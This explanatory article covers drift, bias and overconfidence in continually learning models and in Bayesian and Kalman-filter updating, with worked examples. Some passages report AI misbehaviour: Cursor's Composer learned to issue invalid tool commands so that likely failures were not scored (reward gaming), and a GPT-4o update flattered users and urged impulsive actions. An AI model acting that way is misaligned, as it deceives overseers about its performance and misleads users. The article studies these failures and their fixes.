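# Conservative and bounded update rules for continually learning models

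## What are continual learning, drift and overconfidence?

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with models that keep learning after their initial training. Usually, a developer trains a model once, freezes its parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) and puts it to use. An online learner's parameters instead keep changing as data arrive. This lets it keep up with new products, new facts or the habits of one user. But it can also lose old skills while learning new ones, which researchers call forgetting, and a run of poor data can move it away from good behaviour, which is called drift. Overconfidence is a separate problem, in which the model is more certain of its answers than its accuracy justifies.

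An update rule is the formula that turns new data into a change in the parameters. Many of the problems an update rule can have appear even in a learner with a single parameter.

### From a running estimate to a neural network

Suppose someone wants to keep an up-to-date estimate of a quantity from a stream of readings. A simple rule is

new estimate = old estimate + a × (observation − old estimate)

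where a, the step size, lies between 0 and 1. With an old estimate of 10, an observation of 20 and a = 0.1, the estimate moves to 11. With a = 1 it would jump to 20, and all earlier readings would count for nothing. If a shrinks as 1/n at the nth observation, the rule yields the plain average of everything so far. If a stays constant, older observations fade: at a = 0.1 the latest reading carries a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, use the constant version to estimate how much reward a situation leads to, and describe it as suitable for environments that change. How large a should then be is a problem in its own right.

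A neural network may have billions of parameters, or weights, but the usual rule for training it has the same shape. It starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. For a language model the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next word, so a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.25 costs 1.39. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight the other way:

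new weights = old weights − a × gradient

A weight with a slope of 3 falls by 0.03 when a = 0.01. The running estimate is a special case of gradient descent. If the loss is ½(observation − estimate)², its slope is −(observation − estimate), and gradient descent gives exactly the first formula. Unlike in this one-parameter case, many answers in a network depend on the same weights, so a step that corrects one answer disturbs others, which is how forgetting starts.

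Fine-tuning continues gradient descent from an already trained model, using a smaller and more specific set of data. It can take only a few dozen updates. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) fine-tuned three models of about a billion parameters on 500 examples per task. With batches of 16, this took roughly 31 updates per task, at a step size of 0.00005. They used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, which holds a million numbers, LoRA at their setting (rank 8) would train two matrices of 8,000 numbers each and add their product to the original.

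Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its answers instead of on correct answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a version for language models in which the model generates answers, a second model scores them, and an algorithm takes gradient steps based on the scores. The score can also come directly from users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives an example from Tab, the model that proposes the next edit in the code editor Cursor. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, while showing one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Training on this reward pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%.

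### Where models keep learning today

Few language models change after every observation. Jackson and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that most providers train on static data sets or paid labellers' work and release a new version every few months. Continual learning then happens in successive rounds. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Huawei and several universities, describes families of models in which an industry model is tuned from a general model and an application model is tuned from the industry model. When a new general model appears, a company either keeps the old one and accepts its limits, or switches to the new one and has to train its specialised skills in again.

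Cursor trained its coding models in this way. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued pretraining an existing model and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. For the next version, Composer 2.5, it went back to the same open checkpoint, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint removes accumulated drift, but the developer must then reteach whatever the new version should keep.

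The same problem arises outside language. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict maintenance needs at Bosch. Over five years, 25 product configurations entered the data, and the volume of sensor readings made it impractical to store everything and retrain. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included plain fine-tuning.

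Training on live user feedback is much faster. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day in 2025, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. Speed matters because the gradient formula Cursor used holds only for on-policy data, meaning suggestions made by the current model. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. By March 2026 the company had extended the method to Composer, its larger coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which they turn user reactions into rewards, adjust all the weights, test the new checkpoint and deploy it if nothing has got significantly worse.

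Some models also adapt at test time, using the inputs they are processing. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines test-time learning as a deployed model changing some stored state, such as its weights, and using the changed state within the same deployment. Saving the data for later offline fine-tuning does not count. Correct answers are usually unavailable at test time, so the learning signal often comes from the model itself. One method trains the model to make more certain predictions, and another trains it on its own guesses, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct.

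*Learning on the Job* (2026) also applies the term "continual learning" to agents that keep their weights frozen and improve through a memory of past feedback. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that persistent agents adapt mostly through stored material of this kind. Such a memory can also go wrong, but updating it involves no gradient step to shrink or cap.

### Three measures of drift

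Measuring drift requires an anchor, an earlier version of the model to compare against. The comparison can use weights, outputs or task scores, and these three measures can give quite different results.

For the weights, the usual measure is ordinary distance: square each weight's change, add up the squares and take the root. For the outputs of a language model it is often the KL divergence,

KL(p‖q) = sum over all answers y of p(y) × log( p(y) / q(y) )

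Suppose the anchor assigns a probability of 50% to each of two answers, and the updated model assigns them 90% and 10%. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so figures from studies that measure the divergence in opposite directions are not directly comparable.

A large change to a model's weights can leave its outputs unchanged, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. A toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another gives the same output with weights 2 and 3 as with 6 and 1, though the two settings are 4.5 apart. Moving from 2 and 3 to 2.5 and 3.5 covers a distance of only 0.7 but raises the output by almost half. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) reports a similar mismatch in an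 image classifier. For most of training, larger changes in the weights from one pass through the data to the next went with smaller changes in the outputs. The distances of the weights and outputs from their starting points did grow together, although the ratio between them changed during training.

Outputs and scores can part company as well. Paula and colleagues fine-tuned their three models first on classifying central bank statements, then on school science questions, then on arithmetic. After each round they measured the KL divergence from the original model on a fixed reference set, and accuracy averaged over the three tasks. The last round moved every model a long way:

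| Model | KL before arithmetic round | KL after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 3.68 | 8.02 | 0.438 | 0.320 |
| Llama | 0.66 | 3.80 | 0.578 | 0.485 |
| Qwen | 0.37 | 3.27 | 0.610 | 0.591 |

Qwen and Llama moved by nearly the same amount, but Llama lost nine points of accuracy and Qwen lost two. Qwen's two-point loss slightly understates the damage, because its arithmetic score fell by 11 points and gains on the other two tasks offset about half of that. Across all 18 checkpoints, including those from a second run with the tasks in reverse order, larger KL divergence went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68). In the reversed run alone, the correlation was −0.29, too weak to distinguish from chance with nine checkpoints. Paula and colleagues treat KL divergence as a monitoring signal rather than a predictor of performance, which seems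 right given these results.

The reason is that KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved, not whether they moved towards the right answers. An example comes from model compression, which also perturbs a trained network. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared two ways of removing weights from one model, matched at a KL divergence of 0.10 and with nearly the same share of changed word choices. One lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8. Felicio did not test fine-tuning, so how often this happens in an online learner is an open question.

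A model's score can also stay steady while many of its answers change, because newly right answers cancel newly wrong ones. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta and colleagues found that accuracy stayed within 1% of the original for most of the compression methods, tasks and models they tried. But under one 4-bit scheme, between 8 and 16% of the answers on a broad knowledge test switched between right and wrong.

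### Certainty and correctness

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model assigns 90% probability to each of a hundred answers and 90 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A task score alone doesn't measure overconfidence, because accuracy can stay at 70% while the stated probabilities rise from 70% to 90%.

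Greater certainty is also not enough to show that a model is overconfident. Its certainty and correctness have to be compared on the same questions. Paula and colleagues tracked entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next words. Llama finished all three rounds with lower entropy than it started with, so it had become more certain, while its arithmetic accuracy was 26 points below the original model's. These results suggest overconfidence but don't establish it, because entropy was measured on the reference set and accuracy on the arithmetic test.

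### Noise and bias

The data used in an update can contain two kinds of error, noise and bias. Noise is error that averages out. If the true temperature is 20, readings of 18, 22, 19 and 21 are all wrong, but their mean is exactly 20. Bias is error that remains however many readings are averaged. If a thermometer always reads two degrees high, its readings average 22, and a running estimate based on them settles near 22.

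Composer's training had both. Jackson and colleagues report that rewards drawn from user reactions are noisy, so they use large batches to detect progress despite the noise. At first, they also discarded every example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, because doing so avoided a bad score. Larger batches would not have fixed this, because every batch left out the same failures. The team fixed it by counting invalid commands as failures. In another case, the reward never penalised the model for code it had not written, so training favoured clarifying questions over risky edits. The share of responses containing edits fell until the team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

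User feedback can cause both kinds of error. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes it as often implicit, composite and noisy, and separates the changes a task requires from refinements that apply only under certain conditions. If an update rule treats one user's conditional request as a correction for everyone, its signal is biased, even if the user was sincere. Noise alone can also cause harm. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods and found that online reinforcement learning adapted best to changed facts but got worse when the reward signal was noisy.

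### Limits on a step and limits on total movement

A conservative update is smaller than the new data alone would suggest, while a bounded update never exceeds a set size, whatever the data. Suppose the running estimate is 10 and a = 0.1. An observation of 20 moves the estimate by only 1, which is conservative, but a faulty reading of 10,000 moves it by 999. Adding a cap of 2 per step makes the update bounded, so the faulty reading moves the estimate no further than a reading of 30 would. A rule can also be bounded without being conservative. With a = 1 and a cap of 50, the estimate moves all the way to any observation within 50 of it.

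A cap on each step does not limit the total change. A thousand steps of size 2 in the same direction move the estimate 2,000 from its starting point. If the direction of each step is random, the typical distance is only about 63, so a per-step cap limits the effect of noise far better than that of bias. A drift budget limits the total change by setting a maximum distance from the anchor. With a budget of 5 around an anchor of 10, the estimate can never exceed 15, however long the bad data continue. Without a per-step cap, it can still move the full 5 in one step. If the true value rises to 30, the estimate still stops at 15.

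Benjamin and colleagues built a version of each for neural networks, measuring change in the networks' outputs. One adds a penalty to the loss for the distance between the network's current outputs and its outputs after an earlier task, computed on a small store of old examples. The other penalises the change in outputs at each step, regardless of where the network started. Both are penalties rather than hard limits, so a large enough reduction in the loss on new data can still outweigh them.

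## Why do biased or noisy data make a learner drift?

Noise keeps a learner moving around the right answer, while bias moves it to a wrong one. Smaller steps reduce the movement caused by noise but only slow the drift caused by bias. The running estimate is simple enough that we can prove both claims.

### How much scatter noise leaves

Suppose the true value never changes, and each observation equals that value plus independent noise with variance s². Rearranging the running estimate's update rule gives

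new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × observation

The errors in the old estimate and the new observation are independent, so their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its weight. If V is the variance of the estimate's error, then

new V = (1 − a)² × V + a² × s²

Each step shrinks the old scatter and adds some new scatter. The two balance when new V equals V, which gives

V = a × s² / (2 − a)

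For s = 1, the standard deviation is 0.23 at a = 0.1 and 0.07 at a = 0.01. A plain average of n readings has variance s²/n, so the estimate with the larger step is as precise as an average of 19 readings, and the estimate with the smaller step is as precise as an average of 199. More data doesn't reduce this scatter. At a = 0.1, the standard deviation is still 0.23 after a million observations because the latest reading always gets a tenth of the weight.

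Noise also moves a learner that starts at the right value. Montana State University's course notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* give the variance after i observations as the formula above times 1 − (1 − a)^(2i). After only ten observations, the standard deviation is 0.21 at a = 0.1 and 0.03 at a = 0.01.

The notes come from quality control, where engineers use the running estimate to detect a shift in a production process. They calculate how far noise alone could plausibly move the estimate and treat anything beyond that as a sign of a real change. In one example, with a = 0.25 and s = 1, the limit is three standard deviations of the estimate, or 1.13, and the estimate crosses it at the sixteenth reading. The same calculation can help tell bias from noise in a learner if someone has a trusted value to compare the learner's estimate with.

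### Why smaller steps do not remove bias

Now suppose that a share e of the observations is too high by b. The average observation then lies e × b above the truth. If D is the average distance of the estimate above the truth,

new D = D + a × (e × b − D)

D stops changing only when it equals e × b. The step size affects only how fast D reaches that value, because each step removes a fraction a of the remaining gap.

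If one reading in ten is 5 too high, the estimate settles 0.5 too high. It reaches 90% of that error after 22 observations at a = 0.1, and after 229 at a = 0.01. The delay helps if someone finds and removes the bad readings in the meantime, because the slower learner is off by only 0.1 after 22 observations. Otherwise, both learners end up with the same error.

The slower learner also looks more reliable because its estimate is steadier, but its average error is the same. With s = 1 for the ordinary noise, the occasional jumps of 5 raise the standard deviation of the readings to 1.8. The estimate then varies around its wrong value with a standard deviation of 0.41 at the larger step and 0.13 at the smaller one.

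Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, extended both results to gradient descent. They added two errors to the true gradient: noise with variance σ², and a bias whose squared length is at most ζ². In the simplest case, the expected loss above the minimum falls to at most

(ζ² + a × L × σ²) / (2μ)

L limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and μ measures how steep the loss becomes away from its minimum. Lowering the value of a reduces the noise term but does not change the bias term. For the running estimate, L and μ are both 1, and the bias term is exactly the loss from an error of e × b.

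A learner with biased gradients still reaches the minimum, only more slowly, if the bias is always smaller than the true gradient and shrinks along with it. Compressing a gradient by keeping only its largest entries causes a bias of this kind.

A constant bias can also keep the learner moving forever, instead of only shifting its end point. In one of Ajalloeian and Stich's examples, the loss has a slope of 1 everywhere to the right of the minimum, and a bias of −2 makes the slope appear to be −1. The learner therefore moves right by a at every step. The running estimate avoids this because correct data move it back more strongly the farther it is from the truth. That may not hold in a neural network. For smooth losses in general, the paper guarantees only that the average slope becomes small, up to a limit set by the bias, which gives little information about the loss itself.

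### False statements in the training text

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the share of false data in a language model's continued pretraining (further training of an existing model on plain text). They took 52 well-established facts and gave each a plausible false alternative, such as Marseille as the capital of France. They presented both versions in the style of news reports, forum posts, encyclopaedia entries and other texts. They then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on this material for about 12,000 steps.

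| False share of the training text | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

The abstract gives "over 55%" for all shares of 50% or more, but the detailed results contradict that. Unclear answers, which matched neither version, mostly stayed between 25 and 35% of the total, so the false answers replaced correct ones and the models did not become noticeably more hesitant.

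The overall rate rose roughly in line with the false share, consistent with the formula e × b. But individual answers flipped abruptly, after long stretches with little change. Churina and colleagues measured each belief as the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the false one, and counted a flip when this margin fell below zero.

A model's answer can flip suddenly even when the model is changing gradually. If a margin falls steadily from 3 to −1, the answer changes only when the margin crosses zero. Results for the 3-billion-parameter model suggest that margins can fall either suddenly or gradually. When all the text was false, the average margin on the first token of the answer fell from +0.5 at step 100 to −4.8 by about step 1,160, or odds of roughly 120 to 1 for the false answer. It fell only to −7.3 over the remaining 10,000 or so steps. When half the text was false,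 the margin was −0.6 midway through training and −1.5 at the end. In either case, a developer who checked only the answers would have had less warning than one who tracked the margins.

General benchmarks were of little use for detecting the drift either. Average scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by no more than about 1.3 points in any condition. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 52.9% to an average of between 37 and 41%. Churina and colleagues attribute this drop to the false statements, but in their control experiment the same model, trained for as long on true statements only, had lost 15 to 17 points by its later checkpoints. At that size, most of the drop seems to come from training on such a narrow set of text.

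The percentages also have limited meaning for ordinary training, because the experiment's text covered only the test facts. A 10% share therefore means that one in ten statements about those facts was false. In a normal refresh, the same false statements would be mixed with a lot of unrelated text, and the experiment did not measure how quickly the model would learn them there. Someone could also plant false statements deliberately, which raises separate problems.

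### Drift from correct data

Drift does not require false data. The personalisation study by Paula and colleagues used standard training sets, and its models still moved far from their starting point. The study trained a single LoRA adapter through all three tasks and also tested each checkpoint on later tasks. It never trained on the reference set. Each result is an average over three runs with different random seeds.

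After the first round, on central bank statements, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.47 for Qwen, 0.49 for Llama and 3.02 for Gemma. All three trained on the same examples with the same step size, so neither the data nor the step size alone determines how far a model moves. Qwen's divergence fell to 0.37 after the science round before jumping in the arithmetic round, so movement did not build up steadily either.

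Arithmetic caused the largest rise in divergence in every model, whether it came first or last. In the reversed order, the final divergences were 7.45 for Gemma, 3.36 for Qwen and 3.17 for Llama, each within 0.7 of its value in the original order.

The round of arithmetic training also made the models worse at arithmetic. Gemma lost 21 points, Llama 20 and Qwen 11. The format of the examples may be the cause, though Paula and colleagues did not test this. Each target was only the final number, which could have taught the models to skip the intermediate steps. If so, the data were biased even if every answer was correct.

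### Ratings from users

People may rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. A model trained on their ratings can then become sycophantic, flattering users and affirming their views even when those views are wrong. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if human preference data favour answers that accept the user's premise, a reward model trained on those data gives higher scores to agreement. Reinforcement learning against that reward then strengthens the model's tendency to agree.

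By OpenAI's account, this happened to GPT-4o. ChatGPT offered the model until February 2026, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI released an update to it on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, each with its own weight. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

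A change of weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.90 to 0.64. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.70, so training now favors it even though neither signal has changed.

Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in the release process, and it released the model because of the positive user signals.

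A larger A/B test would probably not have changed that decision. The company's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and usage patterns. The test therefore shared a source of bias with the new reward.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

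How much of the blame belongs to the ratings is uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the changes. Research on sycophancy in general is divided:

- *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate.
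- *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and in fine-tuning on example answers, with preference training in a secondary role.

Neither result rules out OpenAI's explanation, because a model can acquire a tendency to flatter early in training and then flatter much more once a later update rewards it.

### When a model changes its own data

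Bias can also come from the learner itself, because a deployed model can influence the data it later trains on. Cursor's models, for example, learn from reactions to their own suggestions, so a model that stops making one kind of suggestion also stops getting feedback on it. *Performative Prediction* (2020) formalizes such loops. Its examples include traffic forecasts that alter traffic and recommendations that shape people's preferences. Repeated retraining may lead to a stable point, where the model fits the data it helps produce and further retraining leaves it unchanged.

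The running estimate shows what a loop does to bias. Suppose that for every unit by which the estimate exceeds the truth, the average observation rises by k. The average observation then lies e × b + k × D above the truth, and the estimate settles where D equals that amount:

D = e × b / (1 − k)

In the earlier example the settled error was 0.5. It doubles to 1 with k = 0.5 and reaches 5 with k = 0.9. At k = 1 or more the estimate never settles, because each rise in the estimate raises the data by at least as much. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports, from earlier work, the general condition that the data's sensitivity to the model must be small relative to the curvature of the loss. The curvature is 1 here, so this condition also requires k to stay below 1.

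The final error again does not depend on step size. The loop also slows the error's growth, since each step now closes only a × (1 − k) of the remaining gap. With a = 0.1 and k = 0.9, the estimate needs 229 observations to close 90% of the gap, ten times as many as without the loop. An error that eventually grows to 5 could easily go unnoticed in a short trial.

Some loops reduce errors instead. If a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers elsewhere, k is negative, and at k = −1 the settled error halves to 0.25. A model that trains on its own guesses is at the other extreme, because it generates much of its own training data.

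The feedback loop weakens when some of the data come from sources the model does not influence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* cites work in which fresh or accumulated real data stabilised repeated training on generated text. In the running estimate with k = 0.9, drawing half the readings from an independent source would lower k to 0.45. Even if the independent readings contained the same share of errors as the others, the settled error would fall from 5 to 0.9.

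## Why does repeated or correlated evidence make a learner overconfident?

A running estimate is a single number that doesn't show how far off it might be. A Bayesian learner also keeps a variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. The usual formula for that variance assumes that the observations are independent. If they repeat one another or share an error, the learner counts the same evidence many times, and its calculated uncertainty falls well below its real error.

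### A thousand readings with the same error

Suppose a learner starts with no information about a temperature and receives n readings, each with independent, normally distributed noise of variance s². Bayes' rule then gives a normal distribution centred on the average reading, with variance s²/n.

Let s = 1, and suppose a badly mounted thermometer adds 0.3 to every reading. After 1,000 readings, the learner's stated standard deviation is √(1/1,000), or about 0.03, but its real error is about 0.30, more than nine times as large. After 100,000 readings, the stated standard deviation is 0.003 and the real error is still 0.30.

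The learner can't discover the shared error from its own data. Its estimate includes that error, so the readings scatter around the estimate with a standard deviation of 1, as the model assumes. To detect the error, the learner needs outside information, such as a second thermometer or a record of how far off thermometers of this type tend to be.

### Effective sample size

How much are correlated readings worth? Suppose each has variance v and any two have correlation r. The variance of their sum contains n terms of size v and n(n − 1) terms of size r × v. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

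(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

An average of m independent readings has variance v/m, so the correlated readings are worth

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

To apply this to the thermometer, treat 0.3 as the typical size of the mounting error across many thermometers. Then v = 1 + 0.09 = 1.09 and r = 0.09/1.09, or about 0.083. The thousand readings are worth only 12 independent ones. Collecting more hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r. Even a small correlation matters once n is large:

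| Correlation r | 100 readings | 1,000 readings | 1,000,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.083 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Exact copies are common in sensor networks. The lecture slides for Linköping University's *Sensor Fusion* (2010) describe information loops, in which a station updates several times on the same sensor reading. For example, a station's own reading can come back to it inside a neighbour's message. The repeated updates make the resulting variances too small.

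Training text also contains copies, and a language model that minimises the usual loss learns to match frequencies. If nine of ten articles give one founding date for a company and the tenth gives another, the loss is lowest when the model assigns 90% probability to the first date. This is true even if eight of the nine copied the other one, so that there are only two independent sources and they disagree.

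The false-facts experiment by Churina and colleagues suggests that repetition can raise a model's confidence without adding evidence. When every statement was false, the 3-billion-parameter model's confidence in the false answers kept rising long after it had adopted them, and ended at odds of about 1,500 to 1. The later texts only reworded the same claims. Training on pseudo-labels is a more extreme case, because a model's own guesses bring in no outside evidence.

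### Why an overconfident learner stops responding

Overconfidence also affects what the learner does with new data. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking things such as a spacecraft's position, shows why. Let P be the stated variance of the current estimate and R the noise variance of a new reading. For a single quantity, the filter computes

gain = P / (P + R)

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (observation − old estimate)

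new P = (1 − gain) × P

This is the running estimate again, but with a step size that depends on the learner's estimated uncertainty. The estimate moves halfway to the new reading if P equals R, and a tenth of the way if P is a ninth of R.

After the thousand thermometer readings, P and the gain are both 0.001. Suppose someone then repairs the thermometer. The estimate is 0.30 too high, but the first correct reading removes only about a thousandth of the error. It takes 1,000 correct readings to halve the error and 9,000 to remove 90% of it. If P had matched the real variance of 0.091, the gain would have started at 0.083, and 99 correct readings would have removed 90% of the error.

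The problem is worse when the true value changes over time. If the true temperature rises by 0.01 per reading from the start, it has risen by 10 after 1,000 readings. The estimate is the average of all the readings, so it has risen by only 5, but its stated error is still 0.03.

Engineers call this failure filter divergence. *Divergence of the Kalman filter* (Fitzgerald, 1971) showed that the filter's mean-square error can grow without limit under certain conditions. NASA (2020) recommends that operators of spacecraft navigation filters be able to reset the stated covariance (the version of P for several quantities at once) without changing the current estimate. In the thermometer example, resetting P to 0.09 after the repair would restore most of the learner's ability to correct itself, but someone would first have to notice that the filter needed a reset.

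### Giving each observation less weight

A learner can also weaken the evidence from the start by raising the likelihood (the probability of the data under each candidate value) to a power η between 0 and 1. At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. Statisticians call the result a tempered or generalised posterior. With normal noise, the power has the same effect as dividing the noise variance by η, so the stated variance becomes s²/(η × n).

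Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested this with a different wrong assumption. Their model assumed equal noise everywhere, but about half of the data points lay exactly at (0, 0) and the rest were noisy. The correct curve was a flat line. Given 100 points and a choice of polynomials up to degree 50, ordinary Bayesian updating fitted the noise and predicted badly.

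The SafeBayes algorithm performed much better with η at about 0.4. It tries several values of η, and for each one it goes through the data in order and measures how well random draws from the current posterior predict the next point. It then keeps the value with the lowest total prediction loss.

In the thermometer example, η = 0.4 raises the stated error only from 0.03 to 0.05. A power of 0.011 would give the correct 0.30 after 1,000 readings, but after 100,000 the stated error would be back at 0.03, because a fixed power slows the shrinking but doesn't stop it. The estimate doesn't improve either, since with no prior information it remains the plain average.

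SafeBayes would not find the power of 0.011. It scores each η by its predictions of later readings, and those readings contain the same 0.3 error. The average is the same for every η, so η changes only the part of the loss due to the posterior's spread. That part is smallest at η = 1, so SafeBayes would choose ordinary Bayesian updating. The method can correct only false assumptions that show up in later predictions, as unequal noise did in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments.

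### Putting a floor under the variance

A forgetting factor stops the shrinking altogether. Precision is the inverse of variance, and in ordinary updating each reading adds 1/R to it. With a forgetting factor λ slightly below 1, the learner first discards a little of the precision it has built up:

1 / new P = λ / P + 1 / R

P then settles at (1 − λ) × R and the gain at 1 − λ, so the learner keeps a running estimate with a constant step size. With λ = 0.91 and R = 1, the stated error never falls below 0.30. After the thermometer is repaired, 25 correct readings remove 90% of the error, compared with 9,000 for the ordinary filter.

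The floor makes the estimate less accurate. Because the learner now relies on recent readings, noise alone scatters its estimate by 0.22. Together with the shared error, that makes the real error 0.37, but the stated uncertainty is only 0.30, so the learner is still somewhat overconfident. Lowering λ to 0.80 makes the stated uncertainty match the real error, but both rise to 0.45, which is 1.5 times the error of the plain average.

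Someone who knows the likely size of the shared error can avoid this drawback by including the error in the model. The learner still uses the plain average of all 1,000 readings but calculates the variance as s²/n + 0.09. Its stated and real errors are then both 0.30.

Covariance inflation also keeps the variance up. Before each reading, the learner either multiplies P by a number above 1 or adds a fixed amount to it. For a single quantity, multiplying is the same as using a forgetting factor. Navigation engineers usually add, and call the added amount process noise. Olson, Russell and Carpenter (2017), in *Precomputing Process Noise Covariance for Onboard Sequential Filters*, describe it as allowing for accelerations that are missing from the model or modeled incorrectly. In the thermometer example, adding 0.0089 before each reading produces the same floor of 0.30.

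For a model with many parameters, adding a constant to each parameter's variance at every update is safer than multiplying the variance by a constant. If recent data carry no information about a parameter, dividing its variance by λ = 0.91 at each update makes the variance more than 12,000 times larger after a hundred updates, so the next relevant observation can move the estimate almost anywhere. Adding 0.0089 at each update instead raises the variance by only 0.89 over the same period.

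Neither method specifies how high the floor should be. The thermometer's own readings don't reveal the shared error, and for a moving target the best gain also depends on how fast the target moves. A floor may also fail to help, since Fitzgerald found that assuming more process noise may or may not correct divergence.

### Combining sources that may overlap

Sometimes a learner receives finished estimates from other learners, and nobody knows how much of their evidence overlaps. The ordinary rule adds their precisions, which is correct only if their errors are independent. Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed in 1997, gives the two precisions weights that sum to one:

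1 / P = ω / P₁ + (1 − ω) / P₂

The combined estimate is P × (ω × x₁ / P₁ + (1 − ω) × x₂ / P₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates. The learner picks the ω between 0 and 1 that makes P smallest.

Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, call an estimate conservative if its stated covariance is at least as large as its actual mean-square error. Covariance intersection guarantees a conservative result for any correlation between its two inputs, as long as both are conservative.

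That condition determines whether the method helps with the thermometers. Suppose two stations average 500 readings each, and all the readings share the 0.3 error. If each station's reported uncertainty leaves out that error, it is 0.045. The ordinary rule lowers this to 0.03 and covariance intersection leaves it at 0.045, so both results are far too low. If each station's reported uncertainty includes the shared error, it is 0.30. The ordinary rule then gives 0.21, which is still too low, while covariance intersection correctly gives 0.30. The method therefore prevents double counting between sources but can't correct double counting within a single source.

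For a single quantity, covariance intersection also never gives a more precise estimate than the better source. Forsling and colleagues give the example of two estimates with variances 1 and 4, where the method keeps the first and discards the second. It becomes useful when the sources are precise in different directions. Suppose one source locates a car with variance 1 from north to south and 4 from east to west, and the other has these figures reversed. With equal weights, the combined variance is 1.6 in each direction, so the total falls from 5 to 3.2. The ordinary rule would give 0.8 in each direction if the errors were known to be independent, so protecting against unknown overlap doubles the stated variance here.

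### Reducing the influence of outliers

A learner can also give less weight to individual observations that look wrong. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, raise the likelihood of each observation to a power that depends on how far the observation lies from the prediction. One of their choices for the power is

1 / (1 + (observation − prediction)² / c²)

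where c sets how quickly the weight falls. In the filter, this amounts to dividing R by the power, so a surprising reading counts as a very noisy one.

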